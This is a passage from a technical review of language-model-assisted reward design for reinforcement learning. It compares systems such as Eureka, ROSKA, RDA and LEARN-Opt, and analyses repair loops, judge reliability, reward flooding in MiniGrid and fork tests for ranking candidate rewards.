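In ORSO, every candidate starts with a new policy. Other systems save time by reusing what an earlier policy has learned. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one of them, ROSKA, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Each new candidate in ROSKA starts from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one. A larger share of the old policy preserves more of its skill but makes habits from the old reward harder to unlearn. ROSKA uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the proportions, testing them in short training runs. It keeps generating rewards until one beats the current best.

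Starting one reward's training from a policy already trained on another can confound the comparison between them. Suppose reward A trains a new policy to 40% success in a million steps. Reward B then starts from that policy and reaches 55% after another million. B appears to be better, but the gain of 15 percentage points also includes the effect of the extra million steps, and A might have reached 60% with the same extra training.

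Starting from the old policy may also give some new rewards an advantage over others. A policy that has learned to push a box with its chest will quickly earn a reward for moving the box, but may have to unlearn that technique to earn one for using both hands. If candidates start with different blends, their policies also start with different levels of skill.

A fairer test would also continue training on A, so that both runs start from the same checkpoint and last the same number of steps. If the aim is a reward that other people can reuse, the winning reward should also be tested by training new policies from scratch with several seeds. Otherwise, the results only show that the reward works as the last stage of one training history.

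Lee and colleagues added a head start to Eureka by loading the best policy from the previous round. Average success on two tasks rose from 0.50 to 0.55, a small gain that is uncertain with three seeds per task. They did not test whether the head start changed the ranking of rewards.

The same problem affects comparisons between whole systems. In the October comparison, RDA and both ERA systems started each round from the best policy so far, while the others trained from scratch. On most tasks a training run lasted one million steps, so by the fifth round an inherited policy could have trained for five million. The extra training may explain some of the ERA systems' lead, but it cannot explain all of it, because RDA had the same advantage and did not consistently beat Eureka.

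### What a success metric can miss

All these comparisons rely on the task metric, and a metric that only records success can give a harmful policy a high score. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 for touching an object, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, touching it after 20 steps is worth 0.82, and after 40 steps 0.67. Training therefore favours the faster movement, and the reward doesn't limit force or acceleration. If both movements always reach the object, the success metric gives both policies 100%, even if the faster one hits the object hard.

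Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in a task where a humanoid robot had to stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. When trained with a reward from Eureka, the robot learned to throw the package. This counted as a success because the package reached the target, so the numerical feedback gave the language model no sign that the reward needed changing.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that even a detailed benchmark reward can give high scores to policies with such faults. Nine of 67 learned policies for humanoid walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the target score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores. A separate measure of human preferences, however, gave a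 low score to the dangerous itch-scratching policy mentioned earlier.

The resulting movements can also be less smooth. *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared its system, RoboForge, with a Eureka-style baseline on 19 tasks and four robots. RoboForge generates an example movement for the policy to imitate and can revise both the movement and the reward. In a user study, 57 participants rated RoboForge's policies 3.97 on average, compared with 2.10 for the baseline's. The baseline's joint accelerations were about five times as high, and its feet slipped about nine times as fast during walking.

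Much of this difference probably comes from the example movements. A version that used them without later revision was much smoother than the baseline and received a rating of 3.60. The baseline was also the researchers' own adaptation of Eureka. The study is therefore better evidence that a reward can produce rough behaviour when it lacks a model of good movement than that Eureka always produces such behaviour.

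A practitioner can reduce the risk by measuring force, acceleration and changes in action separately from success. Strict limits work better than a combined score when safety is at stake. If a combined score rewards success and subtracts a small penalty for force, a large gain in success can outweigh a dangerous impact. A limit on force excludes any policy that exceeds it, whatever its success rate.

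### Judging without a trusted metric

Some tasks have no good metric. Sportsmanship in a race, for example, is easy to recognise but hard to express as a number. Several systems therefore use people or language models as judges of the trained behaviour. A judge is most useful when its errors are independent of the reward writer's. If both overlook the requirement to push a package rather than throw it, the search will keep a policy that throws it. A larger search makes this worse because there are more chances to find behaviour that the judge overrates.

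According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, REvolve (Hazra and colleagues, 2025) has people compare videos of two policies and converts their choices into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. A new reward joins a population only if its rating is at least the population's average. People also write comments, which go into the prompt for the next rewards.

Human judges do not share the language model's particular errors, but they take time and cannot see everything that matters, such as contact force. REvolve's strong results in the two comparisons above do not show how well its human ratings work, because both studies replaced them with a numerical score. In a small test by Ma and colleagues, a person told Eureka in words how a humanoid's running should improve. Twenty people then compared videos, and most preferred the resulting gait to the one from Eureka's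 best reward, even though the robot ran a little more slowly.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge policies trained in a racing game. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, and the system trained policies on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of policies, using video and driving data, and the system ranked the policies by its preferences. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote feedback for the next round.

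The judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Between people | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video and driving data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using driving data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video only | 63.0% |

Choosing between two policies at random would match the people's choices about half the time, so video alone helped the model only modestly. The people had only video, which suggests that the model relied mainly on numbers they did not need.

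The researchers set limits on the final policies' collisions and time off the track, based on GT Sophy, a superhuman racing system. With human feedback, all ten searches produced a policy within these limits. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, only three did. GPT-4.1 chose the winners in both versions, so its preferences alone were not enough to reliably produce policies within the limits. The reward writer and the judge were different models, but both came from OpenAI and worked from the same instruction. Even if the judge agrees with people on average, it could still share the reward writer's errors on the few policies that exploit a gap in that instruction.

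The same study tested the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient as a filter before training, using the judge's preferences in place of a person's ranking. It took about 100 preferences for the coefficient to be clearly better than chance at predicting which reward would train the preferred policy. Each round produced only ten preferences, so the filter probably contributed little in four rounds.

RDA uses GPT-5 both to write rewards and to evaluate the results. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, then uses videos of each policy to score every subtask. In the package task, GPT-5 detected that the robot was leaning on the box with its upper body and rewrote the reward to count forward movement only when both hands touched the box.

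On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's, averaging 0.70 against 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower. In a test on two tasks, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka that had a head start raised its instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82. The videos give the model information that the success rate lacks.

RDA's judge is still not independent, because it uses the same model that writes the reward and its input includes the values of the reward's components. If the code for hand contact measures the wrong thing, the error can also distort the judge's assessment. Lee and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4.1, score how well the final policies followed the instructions, but they did not check those scores against human ratings.

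*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system in which the language model creates the metric as well as the reward. Given a description of the task, the model writes three programs, called analysers, that each measure and rank the policies. The system then selects the best reward by a vote among the analysers. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-nano wrote both the rewards and the analysers.

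Voting helps only if the analysers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three analysers picks the worse of two policies 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time. If the same misreading of the task is built into all three, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. When one model writes all three programs from one description, the error rate is likely to be closer to 30%.

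Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks. LEARN-Opt's best reward was comparable to or better than Eureka's best, but the average reward from each system did worse than the default reward on every task. The researchers used metrics written by people to identify the best of the ten rewards, so someone without such a metric would not know which one to keep.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared model judgements with benchmark scores. Claude Opus 5 was about as accurate as human raters on poor policies and slightly more accurate on mid-range ones. On the best policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. A model judge may therefore be accurate enough to reject failures but not to choose between the leading candidates.

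The human ratings came from only two people, both authors of the study. The correlation between these ratings and the benchmark was 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks, but 0.36 for assistive tasks such as feeding and scratching, and 0.26 for humanoid movement. In the assistive tasks, the videos often did not show whether the tool was touching the person. In the humanoid tasks, the benchmark gave high scores to movements that people did not accept as walking or crawling.

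The two ERA systems show how much performance a search loses by relying on a model judge. ERA-S, which used the benchmark's measure, had the highest average on nine of the 20 tasks where systems differed, while ERA-U, which used Claude's judgement, had the highest on three. But ERA-U ranked above all the published systems, including those that used the benchmark's measure. A practitioner without a trusted metric can therefore let a model discard the weak candidates and have people review only the few at the top. The reviewers should see measurements of force and speed alongside the videos.

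## Warning signs in short training runs

Full training runs show which candidate did best but often don't show why the others failed. Wang and colleagues tried to find the cause with much shorter runs. In their method, a policy trains briefly on one reward program, simple rules turn the results into warnings, and the language model uses this feedback to repair the program.

### The repair loop

On MiniGrid tasks, the loop has six steps:

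1. The language model writes a reward program, which must pass the sandbox checks.
2. PPO trains a policy on the program for 500 episodes. This is the probe run.
3. If the policy succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, no further repairs are needed.
4. Otherwise, three rules compare the success rate and the mean reward per episode with fixed thresholds.
5. The model receives its program, the two numbers, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a revision.
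6. After at most three revisions, PPO trains a new policy on the latest program for 3,000 episodes.

The loop takes at most four requests to the language model and 4,500 training episodes (3 × 500 + 3,000). The third revision goes into full training without a probe run, so the loop cannot catch a fault introduced in that revision.

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
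| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Learning plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, rising by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes |

Mean reward distinguishes the two DoorKey faults described earlier, which can't be told apart by success rate alone. The goal-only reward triggers the weak-shaping warning because its 2.3% success rate keeps the mean reward at or below 0.023, while the reward for forward steps triggers the hacking warning.

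The rules also have gaps. A learner that always picks up the key for a bonus of 0.2 but never opens the door has a mean reward of 0.2 and no successes, which triggers neither warning. The plateau rule can never be triggered in a 500-episode probe.

The DoorKey program printed near the start of this reference went through this loop, starting from 29% success. The model first removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for getting further right, and the next probe reached 67%. The second revision raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploring, which brought success to 78%. The last revision dropped the exploration rewards and added a penalty for standing still. Full training with this version reached 99%.

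Values of 29%, 67% and 78% trigger none of the three rules under the published thresholds. The model made these repairs using its own code, the two numbers and the fixed list. The first item on that list forbids per-step bonuses.

### Flooding, misuse of the interface and weak shaping

Wang and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three types. In reward flooding, bonuses given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In misuse of the interface, the reward program reads the environment incorrectly. In weak shaping, the bonuses are too small to guide the learner.

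The bonus of 0.02 per forward step is a case of flooding. MiniGrid's own reward for a success, according to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, is

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

and a failure earns 0. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a limit of 640 steps for the 8×8 grid and an example in which the direct route takes 18 steps, which earns 0.9747. At most 16 of those steps can be forward moves, because the learner also has to pick up the key and open the door. The table compares this route with two ways of using up the whole episode.

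| Behaviour | Total reward | Discounted total (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the goal, 18 steps | at most 1.29 | at most 1.12 |
| Forward and turn in alternation, 640 steps | 6.40 | 1.00 |
| Forward at every step, 640 steps | 12.80 | 2.00 |

If the program rewards the forward action itself, the learner can choose it at every step, even while pushing against a wall. Wide circles need fewer turns than tight ones, so they fall between the last two rows.

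PPO optimises total discounted reward, which is slightly lower for a tight circle than for the direct route. But a learner that has rarely reached the goal has little experience of the direct route, while every forward step earns reward immediately. An untrained policy that chose among the seven actions at random would go forward about 91 times in 640 steps and collect about 1.8 in reward, well above the hacking threshold of 0.5.

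A quick calculation can identify such bonuses before training. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of b at every step is worth up to 100b. The goal reward on the direct route has a discounted value of about 0.82, so a repeatable bonus above roughly 0.008 per step can outweigh it. The 0.01 bonus for holding the key exceeds that limit.

Misuse of the interface often involves the action codes. For example, a program that treats them as directions of travel may reward turning on the spot as if it were progress. Errors in public documentation can add to the confusion. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page lists the toggle action as unused, although the learner needs it to open doors.

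Wang and colleagues labelled 49 programs that had gone through repair to see how common each type of fault was. They counted 23 cases of flooding, 17 of misuse and nine others, only one of which was weak shaping. Misuse was the main fault in MiniGrid, and flooding was the main fault in simulated robotics. Because all the programs had already been selected for repair, these counts do not show how often generated rewards fail in general.

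A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same programs. When it named flooding or misuse, it agreed with the researchers in 32 of 34 cases, but it missed eight of the 23 cases of flooding. The model read code, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well the numerical thresholds work.

### The headline results

In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a separate reward program for each of ten seeds. The table shows average success over the last 100 training episodes.

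| Task | No shaping | One attempt | After repair | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Repair's gains over a single attempt on DoorKey and KeyCorridor are statistically significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons. But in FourRooms, where the learner only has to find its way between rooms, every kind of shaping did worse than none. BlockedUnlockPickup, which requires moving a ball, then fetching a key, unlocking a door and picking up a box, stayed below 1% under all conditions.

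The KeyCorridor average is also unstable. The median seed reached 100%, but one seed reached 19% and another 50%. When Wang and colleagues reran the standard method for other experiments, it averaged 71% over three seeds and 55% over five.

### How much the warnings contribute

The repaired programs had advantages over the first attempts, including more requests to the model, more training and a list of known mistakes. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback to find out which mattered.

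| Feedback to the model | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, list of mistakes and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

With numbers-only feedback, the model received the success rate, the mean reward, and a statement that the results were suboptimal. On KeyCorridor, this feedback led to no better performance than a single attempt. Adding the fixed list of mistakes recovered most of the lost performance there, even without any warning about the model's own program.

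The remaining difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. On DoorKey, one seed reached 1% without the warnings and 100% with them. If that seed had also reached 100% without them, the average in the second row would have been 97.5%, the same as for the full method. A specific warning may have caused the improvement, but one seed is not enough evidence to establish that.

*MLREF* (2026) provides some independent evidence that written analysis helps. Its system builds rewards from a pool of reusable components, and the language model analyzes the previous training run in writing before each revision. With both these analyses and the initial analyses of the task and environment removed, performance on three tasks averaged 53.3% of the full system's. The largest drop was on a block-stacking task where even the full system's results varied widely, so the size of the effect is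 uncertain.

### Repair compared with selection and longer training

Extra training explains little of the DoorKey result. Without shaping, success reached only 4.7% after 4,500 episodes. Rewards written in one attempt reached 57.9%, about the same as after 3,000 episodes. On KeyCorridor, the average for one-attempt rewards rose from 31.2% to 54.8% in the longer runs. In a fair comparison, the repaired rewards therefore lead by about 32 points there, rather than the 55 in the headline figures.

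A simpler way to use probe runs is to write three independent programs, probe each one and fully train on the best. With the same number of episodes as repair, this method reached 92.3% on DoorKey, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. None of the differences from repair was statistically significant, though the 26.6-point gap on KeyCorridor is large enough to matter if it is real.

The DoorKey figure is close to what selection alone should achieve. If a generated program either works fully or fails fully, and works 58.3% of the time, then at least one of three independent programs works with probability 1 − 0.417³ ≈ 0.93. Feedback helps more when good programs are rare, because a small batch may not contain one.

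Wang and colleagues also tested a small population search. The model wrote two programs, the search probed both and selected the better one, and the model wrote two revisions of it using only the numbers. The search then probed the revisions and ran full training with the best of the four programs. Each probe lasted 375 episodes, so the search used four requests and 4,500 episodes, the same as the repair loop.

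| Method | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with warnings | 94.6% | 46.5% |
| Population search | 98.4% | 61.7% |

The search had the higher mean on both tasks, although neither difference was statistically significant. It scored higher possibly because it probes every program before choosing one, while the repair loop always continues from the latest revision and never probes the final one. *MLREF* avoids this weakness by returning to its best set of components whenever a revision lowers performance or fails to run.

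### A better first prompt

The repair figures in the last table are lower than the headline figures because they come from a separate experiment that used the fuller prompt described earlier, which already advised against repeated bonuses. For each seed, the repaired and unrepaired conditions started with the same program and training seed, so the comparison isolates the effect of repair.

| Model | Task | First program | After repair | Difference (95% interval) |
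|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

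None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction sets a stricter threshold for each test because a false positive is more likely across six tests than in one.

The Opus result on KeyCorridor shows how little the test could detect. Repair improved four of the ten seeds and left six unchanged. The test calculates the probability of a result at least this one-sided if each change were equally likely to be positive or negative. Four changes in the same direction give a p-value of 2/2⁴ = 0.125, the lowest possible with four changes. Correcting for six tests raises it to 0.75, so repair could not have passed.

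The experiment therefore shows that the large headline gains from repair do not necessarily carry over to a good prompt, but not that repair is useless with one. Haiku's first programs also scored about 21 points higher on each task with the fuller prompt than in the main experiment, though results varied so much between seeds that this gain is uncertain too. Documenting the interface and listing common mistakes in the first prompt takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do that before building a repair loop.

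### False alarms

A false warning may lead the model to remove a working part of the reward. Wang and colleagues checked for this by switching off one rule at a time and running each version with three seeds.

| Active rules | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93% | 71% |
| All except reward hacking | 95% | 100% |
| All except weak shaping | 64% | 100% |
| All except plateau | 97% | 18% |

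They read the rise on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% as a sign that the hacking rule gave false alarms and prompted harmful revisions. The last row weakens that reading. The plateau rule never fires in 500-episode probes, so switching it off leaves the method unchanged, yet success fell by 53 points. If an identical method can differ by that much between two sets of three seeds, a rise of 29 points may also be chance. The drop on DoorKey without the weak-shaping rule may be chance too, since a single failed seed could produce it.

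The thresholds themselves are still likely to cause false alarms. The second revision in the DoorKey example gave 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door. A learner that reliably earns both rewards but has not yet found the goal has a mean reward of at least 1.0 and no successes. This triggers the hacking warning, even though the learner has mastered all but the last part of the task.

The clearest failure was in locomotion tasks, where simulated robots learn to run or hop and receive a dense reward for speed. These tasks have no point at which the robot succeeds, so the software recorded every episode as a failure. Because the success rate was 0 while the mean reward could reach about 2,000, the rule for detecting reward hacking was triggered in every round. In response, the model removed useful terms from the reward.

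On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the average return was 2,040 after these repairs and 2,190 with rewards from a single attempt. Results vary so much between seeds that this drop is uncertain, but the cause of the false alarms is clear. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, repair brought the return to 525. Training on the standard reward for the same total of 1,600 episodes reached 882, so the extra episodes would have been more useful for training.

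Wang and colleagues then replaced the success-based rules for these tasks with rules that trigger a warning if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5% between the first and second halves of the probe. This stopped the false hacking alarms but did not clearly improve returns, which were 2,215 on HalfCheetah and 472 on Hopper. If the return comes from the candidate reward, a rising trend is also weak evidence of progress, because a learner that exploits a faulty bonus also earns more over time. Dense-reward tasks still need a separate task metric, such as distance travelled without falling.

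### How long to probe

Wang and colleagues report that longer probes reduced failures on hard tasks. After 500 episodes, a learner may have a low success rate because the reward is faulty or because it has not had time to find the goal. The loop revises the reward in both cases if success is below 95%. When the success rate is 78% and still rising, the learner may need only more training, and a revision could make the reward worse.

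Longer probes quickly add to the amount of training, however. Three probes of 500 episodes add 50% to the final run of 3,000, and three of just over 1,000, the minimum for the plateau rule, would double the total. Printing the success rate at several points in the probe requires no extra training and helps to distinguish slow learning from none. Even a longer probe may favour the wrong candidate if the ranking changes as the learner improves.

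### When a better reward can help

Repair changes the reward program, so it can help only if the choice of program makes a difference to the result. For a program f and the final performance J of a policy trained on it, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

The first part is the variation between the average results of different programs. The second is the variation between training runs on the same program.

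Wang and colleagues estimated these parts by training each of five generated programs with the same five seeds, for 25 runs per task. This design can also separate the effect of the seed from a residual. The residual includes cases where a program works with some seeds and fails with others, and other chance variation.

| Task | Reward program | Training seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
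| KeyCorridor | 50.2% | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19.3% | 23.4% | 57.3% |
| Hopper | 7.3% | 30.1% | 62.6% |

On DoorKey, success depends almost entirely on the program rather than the seed, so replacing a bad program can turn failure into success. On Hopper, the program accounts for only 7.3% of the variance, so a program one standard deviation better than average would improve the result by about 27% of the standard deviation between runs (√0.073 ≈ 0.27). More training or a better-tuned algorithm would probably help more.

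Five programs are too few to estimate the program's share precisely. The 95% interval for that share is 66% to 100% on DoorKey, 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor, and 0% to 63% on Hopper, so only the DoorKey result clearly supports repair.

A small share can also occur either because all the programs are good enough or because they all fail, as on BlockedUnlockPickup. If they all fail, a very different reward might still help, but the programs that the model usually writes provide no evidence of this. Telling the two cases apart requires the average success rate as well as the variance.

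### Setting the thresholds

Before using any rule based on success, a practitioner should replay a known success and check that the environment records it as one. If the task has no definition of success, the practitioner should turn off the hacking and weak-shaping rules.

A single cutoff for mean reward cannot suit every program, because each has its own scale. A better cutoff is set above the total of the one-time bonuses a learner can collect without finishing the task. In the first DoorKey program, these were 0.20 for the key and 0.25 for the door, or 0.45 together, so a cutoff of 0.5 is reasonable. If each bonus were 0.5, the cutoff should be above 1.0. If a learner with few successes exceeds the cutoff, the excess must come from a repeated reward, which the hacking rule should detect.

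Logging each component separately, as Eureka does, shows which line of the program is responsible for a problem. *MLREF* also measures the correlation between each component and the task score during training. It compares their changes over 30 steps as well as their levels, because any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. A component that grows while the task score stays flat is worth inspecting first. One that hardly changes may be badly scaled or impossible for the learner to optimize, and *MLREF* suggests in its prompt that it be rescaled or removed.

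The rules need testing on rewards with known properties. A practitioner can run probes with several seeds for each of three rewards: a hand-written reward that works, the goal reward alone, and a version with a deliberate per-step bonus. They can then count the correct and false warnings. Testing the rules this way is more reliable than choosing the thresholds that give the highest final success, since three-seed averages on KeyCorridor changed by 53 points without any real change to the method. The working reward also shows how many episodes a probe needs before success starts to rise.

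The wording of a warning may affect how the model repairs the reward program. Wang and colleagues note that strong labels such as "REWARD HACKING DETECTED" may push the model to overcorrect. A message that gives the measurements, such as a 4% success rate and a mean reward of 3.1, of which 2.9 came from forward steps, shows which line is faulty without prompting changes to the rest of the program. The revised program should get its own short training run, and the previous version should be kept in case the revision does worse.

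## Why a weak learner can rank rewards wrongly

A short training run tests a reward only on the behaviour that occurs during the run. If the learner rarely reaches the part of the task where two candidate rewards differ, the run gives little evidence about which is better, and their ranking may be due to chance. The problem is greatest in tasks with stages, such as FrankaCabinet, where the robot arm has to grasp a handle before it can open the cabinet.

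### Two rewards that differ only after the grasp

Two candidate reward functions might give identical rewards until the arm grasps the handle, after which one rewards pulling and the other rewards only keeping hold. If a learner grasps the handle in 1% of episodes, a batch of 100 training episodes has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no grasp, in which case both functions lead to the same update. If a learner grasps the handle in 30% of episodes, the rewards differ in about 30 episodes per batch, so policies trained on them soon diverge.

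The difference is also harder to measure in a weak learner. Suppose a policy trained on the pulling reward opens the cabinet in 60% of the episodes where it grasps the handle, and a policy trained on the holding reward does so in 20%. Each policy gets 100 test episodes.

| Grasp rate | Success with pulling reward | Success with holding reward | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
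| 30% | 18% | 6% | 12 points | 4.5 points |

At the 1% grasp rate, the difference is less than half its standard error, and in about 45% of such comparisons neither policy would succeed even once. Making the difference as clear as it is at 30% would take about 3,500 test episodes per policy. But extra testing cannot make up for a lack of practice, because a policy that has almost never held the handle has had little chance to learn what to do with it under either reward.

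Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, put this dependence into a formula. They define a reward's usefulness as the performance of the policy after the learner has updated on that reward, then derive an approximation that needs no update. In its simplest form it is

I(R) = E[ d(s) · π(a|s) · (A(s,a) − Ā(s)) · (R(s,a) − R̄(s)) ]

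The average E runs over the states s and actions a of the current learner, which chooses action a with probability π(a|s). d(s) is how often a target policy that already does the task well visits state s, and A(s,a) is the advantage of action a under that policy. Ā and R̄ are the averages of A and R over the learner's choices. The product of the two brackets is positive when the reward favours an action that is better than the learner's average action.

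The average is taken over the states the learner visits, so a difference between two rewards after the grasp counts only as often as the learner reaches that stage. If the grasp rate rises from 1% to 30% and everything else stays the same, that difference contributes 30 times as much to the average. Devidze and colleagues redesigned rewards for the learner's current policy. On two small navigation tasks, these rewards led to faster learning than fixed rewards, especially across five learners with different starting policies. But the formula needs a reasonably good target policy, which someone still searching for a reward usually lacks.

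*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for language-model training. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward across the outputs that the learner is likely to produce. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when p is 1% and 0.21 when p is 30%. The minimum time is therefore about 2.8 times as long for the weaker learner, and the real delay can be much longer.

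Their work also shows why a success rate does not fully describe competence. They constructed two reward functions, each favoring a different good output, and two groups of starting policies with the same average performance. Each group can produce only one of the two outputs with non-negligible probability, so it learns quickly from the reward for that output and extremely slowly from the other. Two robot learners with the same success rate could likewise rank rewards differently because they reach different states.

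### An uninformative comparison or a change of winner

The claim that early comparisons are uninformative, because the policies barely differ, is easy to confuse with the claim that a reward is useless early in training and useful later.

Early and late rankings can differ because early comparisons are uninformative or because a reward becomes useful only later in training. Repeating the comparisons helps distinguish these explanations. If early comparisons are uninformative, early repeats will produce different winners, while later repeats will agree. If a reward becomes useful later, early repeats will agree on one winner and later repeats on another. In the first case, a practitioner should wait before choosing a reward, whereas the second is a reason to consider switching rewards during training.

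A few hundred updates from a saved checkpoint are a different training procedure from a full run, so the best reward for one need not be the best for the other. When the best reward really does change, the early comparison is still right about what helps the learner at that moment, but it wrongly predicts the final result.

### The fork test

Wu and colleagues compare candidates with a fork test, which works as follows:

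1. Save the learner at checkpoint t, including its policy, its critic and the internal state of the optimiser.
2. Make one copy for each of the K candidate rewards.
3. Train each copy on its candidate for L updates, the fork horizon.
4. Score every copy on the task metric.

If J(h) is the score of the copy trained on candidate h, the winner ĥ is the candidate with the highest J, and its margin is its lead over the runner-up:

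m = J(ĥ) − max J(h) over all h ≠ ĥ

The researchers repeat the test and calculate its reliability, the share of repeats won by the most frequent winner. They call a checkpoint informative at a given horizon if the reliability is at least 0.75 and the lower 95% confidence bound of the margin is above 0.01. All copies start from the same learner and train for the same length of time, so none has the head start that confounds comparisons between inherited policies.

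With M checkpoints, K candidates and a horizon of L updates, the test takes M × K × L updates. Four checkpoints, three candidates and a horizon of 400 take 4 × 3 × 400 = 4,800 updates, and four repeats bring the total to 19,200. Testing shorter horizons needs no extra updates, because a practitioner can score the same copies after 50, 100 and 200 updates on the way to 400.

The reliability threshold is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues report only reliabilities of 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, which fits four repeats. With three candidates, one must win at least two of the four repeats, so the reliability can't fall below 0.50. If all three candidates are equally good, it reaches at least 0.75 a third of the time. If one is clearly worse and the other two are equal, that chance rises to 62.5%.

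The margin condition has to exclude these lucky cases, but the margin as defined can never be negative, so even equal candidates have a positive average margin. For example, if the scores of three equal candidates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner leads by about 0.04 on average. It is safer to choose two candidates and subtract their scores in the same order in every repeat, so that a reversal counts as a negative value.

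### The FrankaCabinet grid

Wu and colleagues ran the test on three candidates for FrankaCabinet at four checkpoints and four horizons. Each cell below gives the most frequent winner, the reliability and the average margin, with a tick where the result met the criterion. The letters replace the original candidate codes.

| Checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
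| 500 | A, 0.75, 0.000 | A, 0.50, 0.000 | A, 0.50, 0.001 | A, 0.50, 0.016 |
| 1000 | B, 1.00, 0.014 | C, 0.50, 0.008 | C, 1.00, 0.092 ✓ | C, 1.00, 0.088 ✓ |
| 1500 | B, 0.75, 0.051 ✓ | B, 1.00, 0.056 ✓ | C, 0.50, 0.025 | C, 1.00, 0.094 ✓ |
| 2000 | B, 0.50, 0.042 | B, 0.50, 0.017 | C, 0.50, 0.003 | C, 1.00, 0.044 |

At checkpoint 500, the rankings are uninformative at every horizon. The copies' scores are almost identical for horizons of up to 200 updates, as one would expect if the learner rarely gets far enough for the rewards to matter. At checkpoint 1000, C ranked first in every repeat with a horizon of 200 or 400 updates, by a margin of about 0.09. Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the learner passes a competence threshold that varies by task.

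The agreement is probably more than luck. All repeats agree in six of the 16 cells, and we would expect about two such cells if the two candidates were equally good. But the rest of the grid does not fit a simple threshold.

At checkpoint 1500, B wins at horizons of 50 and 100 updates and C wins at 400, and all three results meet the criterion. A result can therefore be informative by this definition and still favour a reward that loses over a longer run. The horizon predicts the winner better than the checkpoint does. From checkpoint 1000 onwards, C wins all six comparisons at 200 or 400 updates, and B wins five of the six at 50 or 100.

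The copied critic may contribute to this split. Its predictions fit the reward that the learner trained on before the checkpoint, so if a candidate reward has a different scale, the learner's first updates have to correct those predictions. Training only the critic for a short time before each fork would test this explanation.

At checkpoint 2000, no horizon meets the criterion, so reliability does not simply rise with training. With 400 updates, all repeats choose C, and its lead averages 0.044, but the lower bound is still not above 0.01, so the size of the lead must have varied widely. Wu and colleagues also list the first informative checkpoint for each horizon, which is 1500 for the two short horizons and 1000 for the two long ones, but this list does not show that every horizon fails the criterion by checkpoint 2000.

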